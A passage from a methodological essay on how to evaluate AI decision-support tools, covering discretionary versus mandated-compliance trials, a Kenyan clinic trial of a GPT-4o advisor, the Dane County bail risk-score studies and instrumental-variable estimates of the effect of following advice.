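Researchers can partly settle whether a null result came from bad advice or unused advice by measuring the steps between the advice and the patient's health. In the Kenyan trial, the panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. Records from the AI group had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. The tool therefore changed what clinicians wrote, which means at least some of them used it. The review of red alerts also makes it unlikely that the advice was generally bad.

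Care may have improved less than the better records suggest, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. When Agweyu and colleagues checked particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or whether children with malnutrition got a diagnosis, they found no clear improvement. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

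Two explanations for the null result remain plausible. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may have made little difference to their health. Alternatively, the tool may have helped, but the trial was too small to show it. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a 23% reduction would take about 40,000 patients.

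Forcing clinicians to comply might not have solved this. With its number of patients, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 44% or more. If the true reduction was 23%, full compliance would have had to nearly double it. That is possible, given how much good advice clinicians didn't use, but the process measures can't show whether it would have happened.

The earlier study by Korom and colleagues seems at first to contradict the trial. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 of the same clinics between January and April 2025, with half the clinicians in each clinic randomly assigned to use the tool. Physicians who rated a random sample of records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

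Korom and colleagues give much of the credit to Penda's efforts to encourage uptake. For the first month, clinicians had training but no encouragement, and they left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, whose clinicians couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked in acting on alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards.

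The encouragement probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than those two figures make it seem. The difference between them could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives p = 0.07. Penda also made the software faster and revised its instructions to the model during the first month, which could account for some of the improvement.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their headlines, because one study mainly measured errors in the records and the other patients' health. Both found better records in the AI group, and neither found a clear benefit to patients. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% in the control group (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered.

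The later trial may also have been less likely to find an effect because it began four days after the earlier study ended, at the same chain of clinics. Unless the researchers kept clinicians in their old groups, some of the new control group had just used the tool for up to 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as the tool's users learned to avoid common mistakes. If clinicians kept those habits after losing access, the control group was already benefiting from the tool.

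A hospital can also encourage clinicians to use the tool while leaving them free to refuse, which is how Penda raised uptake. A discretionary trial can test the tool and the coaching as a package, as long as the hospital intends to pay for both. Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool without additional incentives, so their result is a better guide for a hospital that plans only to install the software.

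Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark." A better model would presumably give better advice, but the panel already approved of 91.8% of the red-alert advice it reviewed, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. A newer model might therefore help most by raising fewer unhelpful alerts, so that clinicians take the rest more seriously.

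### Reporting what people did

Process measures can clarify a null result only if researchers publish them. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out CONSORT-AI, which extends the CONSORT guideline to trials of AI. They ask researchers to explain how the system's output contributed to decisions, and to report any analysis of its errors or explain why they did none. They also ask researchers to report any differences between how people made decisions and how the protocol intended them to. In a mandated-compliance trial, those differences include every override outside the stated exceptions. In a discretionary trial, the protocol allows people to ignore the advice, so researchers can meet this requirement without counting how often people ignored it.

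DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, is more demanding. Researchers following it should report how often people used the system, how far they agreed with it, when and why they departed from its advice, whether it changed their minds, and how their performance changed with experience. But DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies in live care, which usually have too few patients to measure effects on health. The reporting instructions for the large trials that can measure those effects are weaker on human behaviour.

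The latest version of the general guideline partly closes this gap. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists the delivery of the intervention among seven new items. In *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to describe the intervention as people actually received it, including, where appropriate, "how participants adhered". In a trial of an advisor, the patients never see the advice, so this will be informative only if researchers treat the clinicians as participants, as Vasey and colleagues recommend.

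Researchers often meet the existing reporting requirements without revealing much about uptake. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* and found that all of them met the item on how the output contributed to decisions. Only 20% reported which version of the algorithm they had tested, so it is hard to tell how far the other results still apply.

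Studies report less on more specific questions. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found that studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI, and only two studies assessed how far people agreed with the system. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support built into health records. Only 22% included a table describing the users, and about 15% of the trials that used alerts measured whether people were tired of them. Only six mentioned whether the site had other decision-support tools. A clinician who already dismisses dozens of alerts a day may also dismiss a good one, and readers of the other 100 trials can't tell whether this happened.

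## The case for measuring the system and the team in one study

Researchers can plan from the start to measure both how good the advice is and how well people do when they are free to use or ignore it. Mandated-compliance and discretionary trials estimate different effects, so neither type of trial can establish the effect that the other estimates. A hospital deciding whether to buy an advisor, and whether to make its staff follow it, needs both estimates. Researchers should at least name the effect their design estimates and, where they can, estimate both effects with the same kinds of people and cases.

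### What each arm adds

A full study would have four arms. In the first, people decide alone. In the second, they see the AI's advice and choose whether to follow it. In the third, they must follow it, apart from safety exceptions. In the fourth, the AI decides alone and nobody can intervene. Courts and hospitals will rarely allow the fourth arm, so researchers usually use recorded advice to estimate the AI-alone result.

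The sceptical person in the earlier example got 710 of 1,000 decisions right alone, 796 with free choice and 850 under a mandate. Comparing each pair of arms answers a different question, and some differences take far more cases to detect than others. The last column uses the same statistical standards as the earlier sample sizes.

| Comparison | What it measures | Difference | Cases needed in each arm |
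|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate against person alone | Value of the advice if people follow it | +14.0 points | 134 |
| Free choice against person alone | Value of giving people access | +8.6 points | 391 |
| Free choice against mandate | Value of letting people override | −5.4 points | 780 |

Any two of these differences give the third only if they were measured with similar staff, similar patients and the same version of the software, which is rare in separate trials. If one hospital gains 14.0 points from a mandate and another gains 8.6 from free choice, the second may have gained less because its doctors were better to begin with. Random assignment within one study removes that explanation.

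The AI-alone figure matters because a team can do better than the person and still do worse than the system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) reviewed studies that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. A trial that compares only people with and without the advisor can report a team as a success without showing readers that the system would have done better alone.

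### Recording advice without showing it

The easiest addition to a discretionary trial is silent running, which means storing the AI's advice for the control group's cases without showing it. If each case has a known right answer, researchers can score the stored advice and measure how well the AI alone does on the same cases that people decided.

Silent running also lets researchers measure how often people would have matched the advice anyway. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge there either releases the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit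 a new crime, and a separate rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than a modern AI system, but it advises in the same way. A computer calculated the PSA for every case, and the judge saw it only in cases chosen at random.

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 948 cases in which the judge had it, which is much less influence than one might infer from the 75.5% alone.

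This method works best when the advice doesn't depend on the person receiving it. The PSA bases its advice on a criminal record, so the advice is the same for every judge. A chatbot's advice depends on what the doctor types, so there is no definite advice to record for a doctor who typed nothing. The system also has to stay the same throughout the trial, as Wang and Baiocchi assume in their analysis, or the stored and displayed recommendations will come from different versions of it.

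### Comparing the judge, the PSA and both together

Scoring the PSA is harder than scoring a diagnosis because researchers can't always find out which decision was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: releasing somebody who then commits a new crime, and demanding bail from somebody who wouldn't have committed one if released. Researchers can count the first kind but not the second, because nobody finds out what the people required to post bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

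The framework deals with this using few assumptions. It assumes that chance decides whether the judge sees the recommendation, and that every case could have been assigned either way. It also assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for example, the judge mentioned the score and the person behaved differently as a result. Finally, showing the recommendation in one case must not affect the judge's decisions in other cases. Researchers don't have to assume they know everything the judge knew, which is an advantage because a judge may learn things from the police or a defence lawyer that the data do not include.

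Imai (2025), a member of the team, gives the counts for new crimes in a talk of the same name. These counts are enough to show how the method works.

| | Judge without the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge with the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

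Mistaken releases fell by 1.07 percentage points when the judge saw the recommendation. To find the change in mistaken bail decisions, consider everyone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Random assignment means that this group makes up the same share of both columns, apart from chance. The judge either released these people, which was correct, or demanded bail, which was a mistake. If correct releases rose, mistaken bail decisions must have fallen by the same amount:

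change in mistaken bail = −(change in correct releases) = −(53.06 − 52.39) = −0.67 points.

(The journal article prints this step with the sign reversed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) have it right in a preprint with the same title, and the final formula is correct in both.)

The total change is therefore −1.07 − 0.67, or about 1.7 points fewer mistakes. We can measure the difference between the columns even though nobody knows how many mistaken bail decisions there were in either one. This difference could easily be due to chance, since a simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 9.0 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of each case and also found no significant improvement. The trial gives no good reason to think the PSA helped, although it can't rule out a modest benefit.

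The judge and the PSA can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. In 195 of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the PSA's recommendation, the PSA recommended bail and the judge chose release, so researchers can see whether the person went on to commit a crime. In another 89, the PSA recommended release and the judge demanded bail, so researchers can't tell what the person would have done if released. The judge was right in all 89 cases if everyone would have committed a crime, and the PSA was right in all of them if no one would have. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 2 × 89 ÷ 943, or about 19 percentage points, wide.

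The cases in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation narrow this range to about 15 points or less. The judge imposed bail against the PSA's advice in only 70 of these 948 decisions, so more of the people whom the PSA would have released were actually released. Because the two groups of cases are alike, researchers can use these people's behaviour to fill in part of what is missing. The more often people agree with an advisor, the more precisely researchers can work out how the advisor would have done alone.

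Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that following the PSA alone would lead to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The range for total errors about new crimes was too wide to say which was better, although the PSA made significantly more of these errors among non-white people. The overall comparison clearly favoured the judge only if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, and no weighting they tried clearly favoured the PSA.

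The same data can test systems that no judge ever used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and it was also harsher than the judge. They also looked for types of case in which following the PSA would improve decisions even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. They found only a few, all with high risk scores and a warning for violent crime, and following the PSA in those cases would have lowered the worst-case error rate by 0.4 points. With a better advisor, this kind of analysis could support a mandate for some cases and free choice for the rest.

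These results come from 1,891 first arrests, part of an interim dataset covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. There is also a limit that more data won't remove. The framework judges a decision only by what the person would have done if released. It doesn't estimate how much crime there would be if judges had to follow the PSA, because some people pay bail and then offend. (Answering that requires sorting people by what they would do under each decision, into what statisticians call principal strata.)

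The assumption that cases don't affect one another may also fail. A judge who sees the PSA in half the cases may start to apply its approach to the others. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose randomising people instead of cases. Some would always have the advisor and some never, while others would gain or lose it at staggered times. Researchers could then separate the effect of first using an advisor from the effect of growing used to it, and see how well people decide after losing it.

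### Two ways of working with GPT-4

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) measured doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone on the same written cases. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others answered first and then consulted it. In both groups, the system could compare the two analyses, point out disagreements and discuss them with the doctor, who was free to reject its advice. Two physicians marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

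| Who answered | Average score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% | First answers from the doctors who consulted the AI second |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | Randomised arm, 43 doctors |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | Randomised arm, 27 doctors |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 of its first answers to doctors who consulted it first |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be its median score of 89.5%.)

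Both ways of working raised scores significantly. The three-point difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.22), and so could the AI's lead over the doctors who used it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it second (p = 0.026). Among doctors who consulted it second, the advice raised the score for these parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

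The trial randomised only the order of work. The doctors who were scored without AI then used it, so some of their improvement may come from a second look at the case. The AI-alone score is based on only 30 answers. The system had also suggested seven next steps when the doctors could give three, so the markers had to assume that its first three were its best.

The study also found that the AI didn't always analyse cases independently when a doctor had already entered an answer, even though it was instructed to. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor working separately on the same case only 3% of the time. Doctors who wanted a second opinion therefore often got back some of their own diagnoses. We would learn little about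 the advice they received by measuring the AI alone, which is a good reason to measure the system and the team together.

The design of the tool seems to matter too. Everett and colleagues compare their results with an earlier trial that used the same cases and marking scheme. In that trial, ordinary GPT-4 scored a median of 92% alone but did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their own trial to their custom instructions. The instructions may explain it, but familiarity with AI is another plausible explanation, because 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

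### How the FDA tests software that reads scans

For software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, the US FDA already recommends testing the system separately from the team, in a standalone test "in the absence of any interaction with a clinician". The manufacturer runs the software on scans that it did not use for development and counts how many abnormalities the software finds and how often it marks a normal area by mistake. The agency also recommends reporting results separately for different kinds and sizes of abnormality, partly so that users can judge how much to trust a mark.

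FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes the second kind of test, a reader study, in which several radiologists each interpret a set of scans with and without the software. If the software is meant to provide a second look, they can read a scan unaided and see the software's marks immediately afterwards. If the marks are available from the start, they do the two readings at least four weeks apart, so that they are less likely to remember the scans. Manufacturers of some products, including those that look for breast cancer on mammograms, must by law show that the software improves readers' performance. A good standalone score is not enough, because readers' performance can also depend on when the marks appear, what they look like and how many there are.

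Reader studies generally leave radiologists free to disagree with the software. If a study restricts how they may change their first interpretation after seeing the marks, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer justify the restriction based on medical practice. The FDA does not ask for a study arm in which radiologists must follow the software. It is hard to say what following this kind of software would mean, since its marks show where to look but don't recommend a decision. A rule that every patient with a mark must have more tests would be strange, and no hospital is likely to adopt it.

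The FDA's approach shows that researchers can measure the system and the team without putting everything into one trial. But manufacturers often test readers on collections of old scans with more disease than usual, and the agency warns that this will probably change how readers perform. The FDA also accepts trials in ordinary practice, but these may need too many patients when a disease is rare.

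### Why an AI-alone score cannot replace a mandate

A sceptic could say that many studies of this kind measure only part of what they are meant to, because an AI's score on written cases does not show what would happen if doctors had to follow its advice with patients. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which details to include. Everett and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that language models may have an advantage on written cases because they learn from similar text. Their marking scheme also gives points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which may be good reasoning but is not treatment.

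When doctors must follow the AI's advice, they have to collect the information, enter it and carry out the advice, and the patient may refuse the test or react badly to the drug. An AI that scores 87% on its own could also do more good than that figure suggests if its mistakes are mostly harmless, or much less if they are dangerous. Running the AI silently on real patients makes the cases realistic, but it can't show what would have happened if the doctor had followed the advice. Only a mandated-compliance arm shows that directly. Researchers without one should describe their AI-alone result as a standalone evaluation, not as the effect of following the advice.

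### What the extra arms cost

Adding a mandate arm makes a trial much larger. In the example above, a discretionary trial needs 391 cases in each of two arms, or 782 in total. A trial large enough to also distinguish a mandate from free choice needs 780 in each of three arms, or 2,340. When outcomes are rare, the trial soon becomes too large to be practical. In the Kenyan clinics, a two-arm trial would need about 40,000 patients to detect a 23% fall in treatment failures. A third arm of the same size would bring the total to 60,000, and the difference between free choice and a mandate would probably be even harder to detect.

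When there is an answer key, researchers can use far fewer cases by comparing the recorded advice with the final decision in each case. The sceptical person's final decision matches the advice in 834 of every 1,000 cases, and a mandate would change nothing in those. In a comparison of separate arms, these cases add random variation but no information about overrides. Detecting the difference between free choice and full compliance takes about 445 cases with the paired comparison and 1,560 with two separate arms. A discretionary trial only slightly larger than the original could therefore answer both questions.

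When only the patient's outcome will show who was right, researchers could randomise the overrides. Everyone would see the advice and decide freely, but chance would determine whether each override stood. With the sceptical person, this would take about 67 overrides from roughly 400 cases, if right decisions always led to good outcomes and wrong ones to bad outcomes. Real outcomes are less predictable, so a real trial would need more. Doctors would also have to accept being overruled at random, with exceptions for safety, and they might override less often if they knew their decision might not stand. This design would suit disagreements with modest stakes, such as small changes to a drug dose. For decisions that could kill a patient, silent running is usually the most that researchers can add to a discretionary trial, and they will have to accept a range of possible answers about a mandate's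 effect.

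## Whether the effect of following advice can be recovered from a trial with free choice

Many trials of AI advisors have no arm in which people must follow the advice. Participants follow some of it and ignore the rest. Researchers can try to estimate the effect of following the advice from these data, but different calculations give very different answers.

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 cases in each arm, 700 cases end well without advice and 740 end well with it, so the intention-to-treat effect is 74% − 70% = 4 percentage points. "Followed" here means only that the final decision matched the advice.

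| | Cases | End well |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |
| With advice | 1,000 | 740 (74%) |
| of which: advice followed | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| of which: advice not followed | 400 | 200 (50%) |

### Comparing followed with unfollowed advice

The simplest calculation compares the last two rows and gives 90% − 50% = 40 points. This can't be the effect of the advice, because a 40-point gain in 600 cases would mean 240 extra good outcomes, and the advised arm had only 40 more than the other arm.

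Most of the gap would have existed without any advice. Suppose the advice made no difference in the 400 cases where people didn't follow it, so 200 of them would have ended well anyway. Without advice, the advised arm would have had about 700 good outcomes, as the other arm did, so the remaining 500 must have come from the 600 cases where people followed the advice. That is 83.3% of those cases, compared with 50% of the cases where people didn't follow it. Differences between the cases therefore account for 33.3 of the 40 points, and the advice accounts for 6.7. This could happen if people mostly follow advice in straightforward cases, which tend to go well whatever anyone decides.

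Adams and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of comparison with real patients in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), monitored 590,736 patients in five American hospitals and prompted a clinician to confirm each warning. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

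Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rate this study at serious risk of bias from confounding. The prompt confirmations were not assigned at random and may have depended on how clear the diagnosis was, how the illness was developing and how many staff were on duty, all of which could also affect survival.

A hypothetical example shows how much confounding could produce the whole result. Suppose 11% of patients with clear signs of sepsis die and 22% of those with unclear signs die, regardless of when a clinician confirms the alert. If 30% of the promptly confirmed patients and 60% of the others had unclear signs, 14.3% of the first group and 17.6% of the second would die. The difference is 3.3 points, even though prompt confirmation saved nobody. Adjustment removes this difference only if the records show how unclear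 the signs were. The imbalance in this example is large, so confounding may well explain only part of the real result. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, in which case the benefit of prompt confirmation would be greater than 3.3 points.

Even perfect adjustment would not show what the alert added, because every patient in the analysis had one. A doctor who already suspected sepsis and was about to treat it would count as having confirmed the alert promptly, so the study at best measures the value of recognising sepsis early, whether or not the software helped.

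Another study in the same review avoids sorting patients by what clinicians did. In 2020, Escobar and colleagues reported on a system that warns of deteriorating patients, which 19 American hospitals switched on at different times. They compared 15,487 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold where the system was running with 28,462 that reached it where the system was not yet on. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). This counts patients whose alerts led to nothing, so selective responses can't distort it. The hospitals that went first may still have differed in other ways, and Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as moderate. (A blood-pressure trial in Cleveland, which the next section describes, includes a post hoc analysis with the same weakness as the TREWS comparison.)

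### The effect in the cases that advice changed

A better calculation relies on random assignment. Suppose the software silently recorded its advice in the control arm, and the unaided decision matched it in 400 of the 1,000 cases. With advice, 600 decisions matched, so the advice changed 200 decisions, or 20% of the total. If advice can help only by changing a decision to match it, all 40 extra good outcomes came from those 200 cases. The effect there was 40 ÷ 200, or 20 percentage points. This is the complier average causal effect, which economists call the local average treatment effect. In general,

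effect in changed cases = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in compliance = (0.74 − 0.70) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20.

The standard justification comes from *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996), which applies the method to the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War. Comparing the death rates of veterans and other men would be misleading, because the two groups differed in many ways before anyone served. But the lottery number that set a man's draft priority was random, and it affected his chance of serving. Angrist and colleagues used it to estimate the effect of service on mortality among men who served because of their number. In a trial of an advisor, random access to the advisor corresponds to the lottery number, and a decision that matches the advice corresponds to military service.

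The calculation sorts cases into principal strata, which here are groups defined by what people would decide in each arm. A case's stratum doesn't depend on the arm it is assigned to, so random assignment gives both arms about the same mix of strata. The table below adds one number to the example: 360 of the 400 matching decisions in the control arm ended well.

| Type of case | Cases in each arm | End well without advice | End well with advice |
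|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matches with or without advice | 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Advice changes decision to match | 200 | 140 | 180 |
| Decision departs with or without advice | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 740 |

The first row comes from the control arm, where every match happened without help. The third row comes from the advised arm, where people saw the advice but didn't follow it. Subtracting both from the totals leaves the middle row, where good outcomes rise from 70% to 90%. Researchers can do this without knowing which row each followed case belongs to.

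Imbens and Rubin, in *Estimating outcome distributions for compliers in instrumental variable models*, list the assumptions that the formula needs. The advice must be assigned at random, and advice in one case must not affect another case. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that being shown the advice affects the outcome only by changing whether the decision matches it, so the first and third rows have the same outcomes in both arms. Monotonicity is the assumption that advice never turns a decision that would have matched it into one that doesn't, so the table has no fourth row.

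An experiment can guarantee random assignment but not the other assumptions needed to estimate the complier effect. Because people learn from repeated advice, Wang and Baiocchi propose versions of this effect that allow a person's earlier exposure to the advisor to influence later decisions.

Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies the random error by five. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference between the arms is about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the interval for the 20-point effect is roughly 0.3 to 40 points, even if the 0.20 is exact. The formula corrects for the dilution of the effect but doesn't restore the statistical power lost when people ignored the advice.

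The complier effect of 20 points also does not show what a mandate would add to free choice. People already followed the advice in all 200 of the changed cases. A mandate would change the 400 cases in which they departed from it, and the complier effect does not cover those cases.

### Why AI advice strains the assumptions

In many drug trials, patients in the control group can't get the drug, so the share of compliers is the share of the treatment group who take it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of political scientists, gives an example in which the complier effect is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, the overall effect divided by the share of compliers. But doctors without an advisor can still make the decision it would have recommended. Researchers who overlooked this in the made-up trial would divide 4 points by 0.60 and get 6.7, which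 is the average effect of showing the advice across all 600 followed cases, including the 400 in which it changed nothing.

The estimate is sensitive to how often unaided decisions match the advice. If 500 of the control arm's decisions had matched, the same outcomes would imply a complier effect of 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40 points. Researchers can't choose between these figures unless they recorded the advice for the control arm without showing it.

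Some people may also react against advice. A doctor who distrusts the software might plan to order a scan, then decide to wait because the software recommends one. Statisticians call such people defiers. De Chaisemartin (2017) points out that when there are defiers, the formula estimates only a weighted difference between the effect in people whom the advice persuades and the effect in defiers.

Suppose the advice moved 300 decisions towards what it recommended and 100 away. The net change is still 200, so the compliance figures look the same. If following the advice improved outcomes by 10 points in the first group and worsened them by 10 in the second, the first group gained 30 good outcomes by following it and the second gained 10 by rejecting it. The total gain is 40, as in the trial, so the formula gives 40 ÷ 200, or 20 points, although the effect in the first group was only 10. De Chaisemartin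 (2014) notes in *Tolerating defiance?* that the result can even have the wrong sign. If the effects are +10 and +40 points, the first group gains 30 good outcomes by following the advice and the second loses 40 by rejecting it. The formula then gives −10 ÷ 200, or −5 points, although following the advice helps in both groups.

De Chaisemartin also shows that a weaker condition than monotonicity is enough. If 100 of the 300 cases have the same average effect as the 100 defiers, the two groups cancel out and the formula gives the effect in the other 200. Researchers have to argue for that match from what they know about the users, because nobody can observe what the same person would have decided in the other arm.

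### Advice that changes decisions without being followed

The exclusion restriction is probably the hardest assumption to defend for an AI advisor. The complier formula requires that advice have no effect on outcomes when people don't follow it, but people often respond to advice by doing something between their own plan and the recommended one. The restriction is easy to confuse with the weaker assumption that advice affects the patient only through the decision, which is usually reasonable but not enough for the formula.

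Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found this in an experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician treated four to six written cases chosen for their difficulty. For each case, the physician picked one of 14 to 16 plans from a grid that combined choices about fluids with choices about drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already scored every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top score for that case. The physicians saw the AI's advice on all but one case, in one of three formats assigned at random.

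| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did better than physicians without advice, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

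They achieved this partly by adjusting bad advice instead of ignoring it. When the recommendation was poor, the share who chose a plan one step away from it on the grid rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it. When the recommendation was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the effects of good and poor advice is too large to be. Physicians tended to accept the AI's fluid plan while changing the drugs, and when the advice was poor, plans one step away were optimal much more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and think that disagreeing with the AI prompted physicians to reconsider. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

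The complier formula gives an implausible answer with these figures. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of optimal choices from 47.1% to 56.3%, or by 9.2 points, and the share of physicians who chose exactly the recommended plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, or by 18.8 points. Dividing 9.2 by 0.188 suggests that following the recommendation improved decisions by 49 points in the cases it changed. But only about 32% of the recommendations were optimal, and physicians took up good and poor ones at similar rates. Switching to the recommended plan could therefore have added at most about 32 points in those cases, even if none of the physicians would have chosen well without it. Some of the rest probably came from physicians who adapted the advice, yet it is included in the formula's estimate of the effect of following it. The estimates are noisy, and Sivaraman and colleagues added the analysis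 of adaptation after collecting the data, so the 49-point estimate is better evidence of a flaw in the method than of any particular effect.

The made-up trial could have the same problem. Suppose the advice led people to reconsider some of the 400 decisions that still departed from it, and this produced 30 of the 40 extra good outcomes. Only 10 then came from the 200 changed cases, so the true effect in those cases is 5 points, not 20. If the advice instead distracted people and cost 20 good outcomes among the 400, there must have been 60 extra good outcomes among the changed cases, and the true effect is 30 points. The trial's totals are the same either way, and the intention-to-treat effect is still 4 points because it doesn't depend on how the advice worked.

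### Sorting people by how their cases would turn out

Researchers can also define principal strata by outcomes instead of decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues did this with the Dane County trial of the PSA, the risk score for arrested people, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). For new crimes, they call a case *safe* if the person would not commit one whether the judge released them or demanded bail, *preventable* if the person would commit one only if released, and *risky* if the person would commit one either way. They assume that nobody would offend because of a harsher decision, although they acknowledge that the financial strain of bail might lead someone to commit a crime.

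A useful score should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones, but nobody can see which type a case is. If someone commits a crime after release, the case could be preventable or risky. If someone pays bail and commits no crime, it could be safe or preventable. However, the judge's decisions affect the number of crimes only in preventable cases, so if crime falls when the judge sees the PSA, the judge must have demanded bail in more preventable cases.

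The trial therefore reveals the direction of the effect, apart from random error, but not its size. New crimes followed 264 of 943 decisions without the PSA (28.0%) and 259 of 948 with it (27.3%), a fall of 0.7 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. The effect on preventable cases is that fall divided by the share of cases that are preventable. Under the limits derived by Imai and colleagues, these counts are consistent with a share anywhere from 0.7% to 41%, so the PSA could have made bail more likely in preventable cases by anywhere from 1.6 to 100 points.

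A more precise answer requires an assumption about why the judge made each decision. Imai and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same access to the PSA, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the person would behave. They can then estimate the share of each type by comparing people whom the judge released with similar people who had to post bail. Across all cases, for example, 29.3% of those released committed a new crime, compared with 22.9% of those who had to post bail, which suggests that 22.9% of cases are risky and 6.4% preventable. The 6.4% estimate is too low if the judge demanded bail from people who were more likely to offend, so the method compares people who are similar in age, sex, race and criminal history.

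With this adjustment, Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk, and stricter with men who were likely to offend. They doubted that the assumption held exactly, because the judge sometimes had information that was not in the data, so they repeated the analysis assuming different degrees of correlation between the unrecorded influences on the judge and those on the person's behaviour. If a finding disappears under a small correlation, it depends mainly on the assumption.

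### What following all the advice would have done

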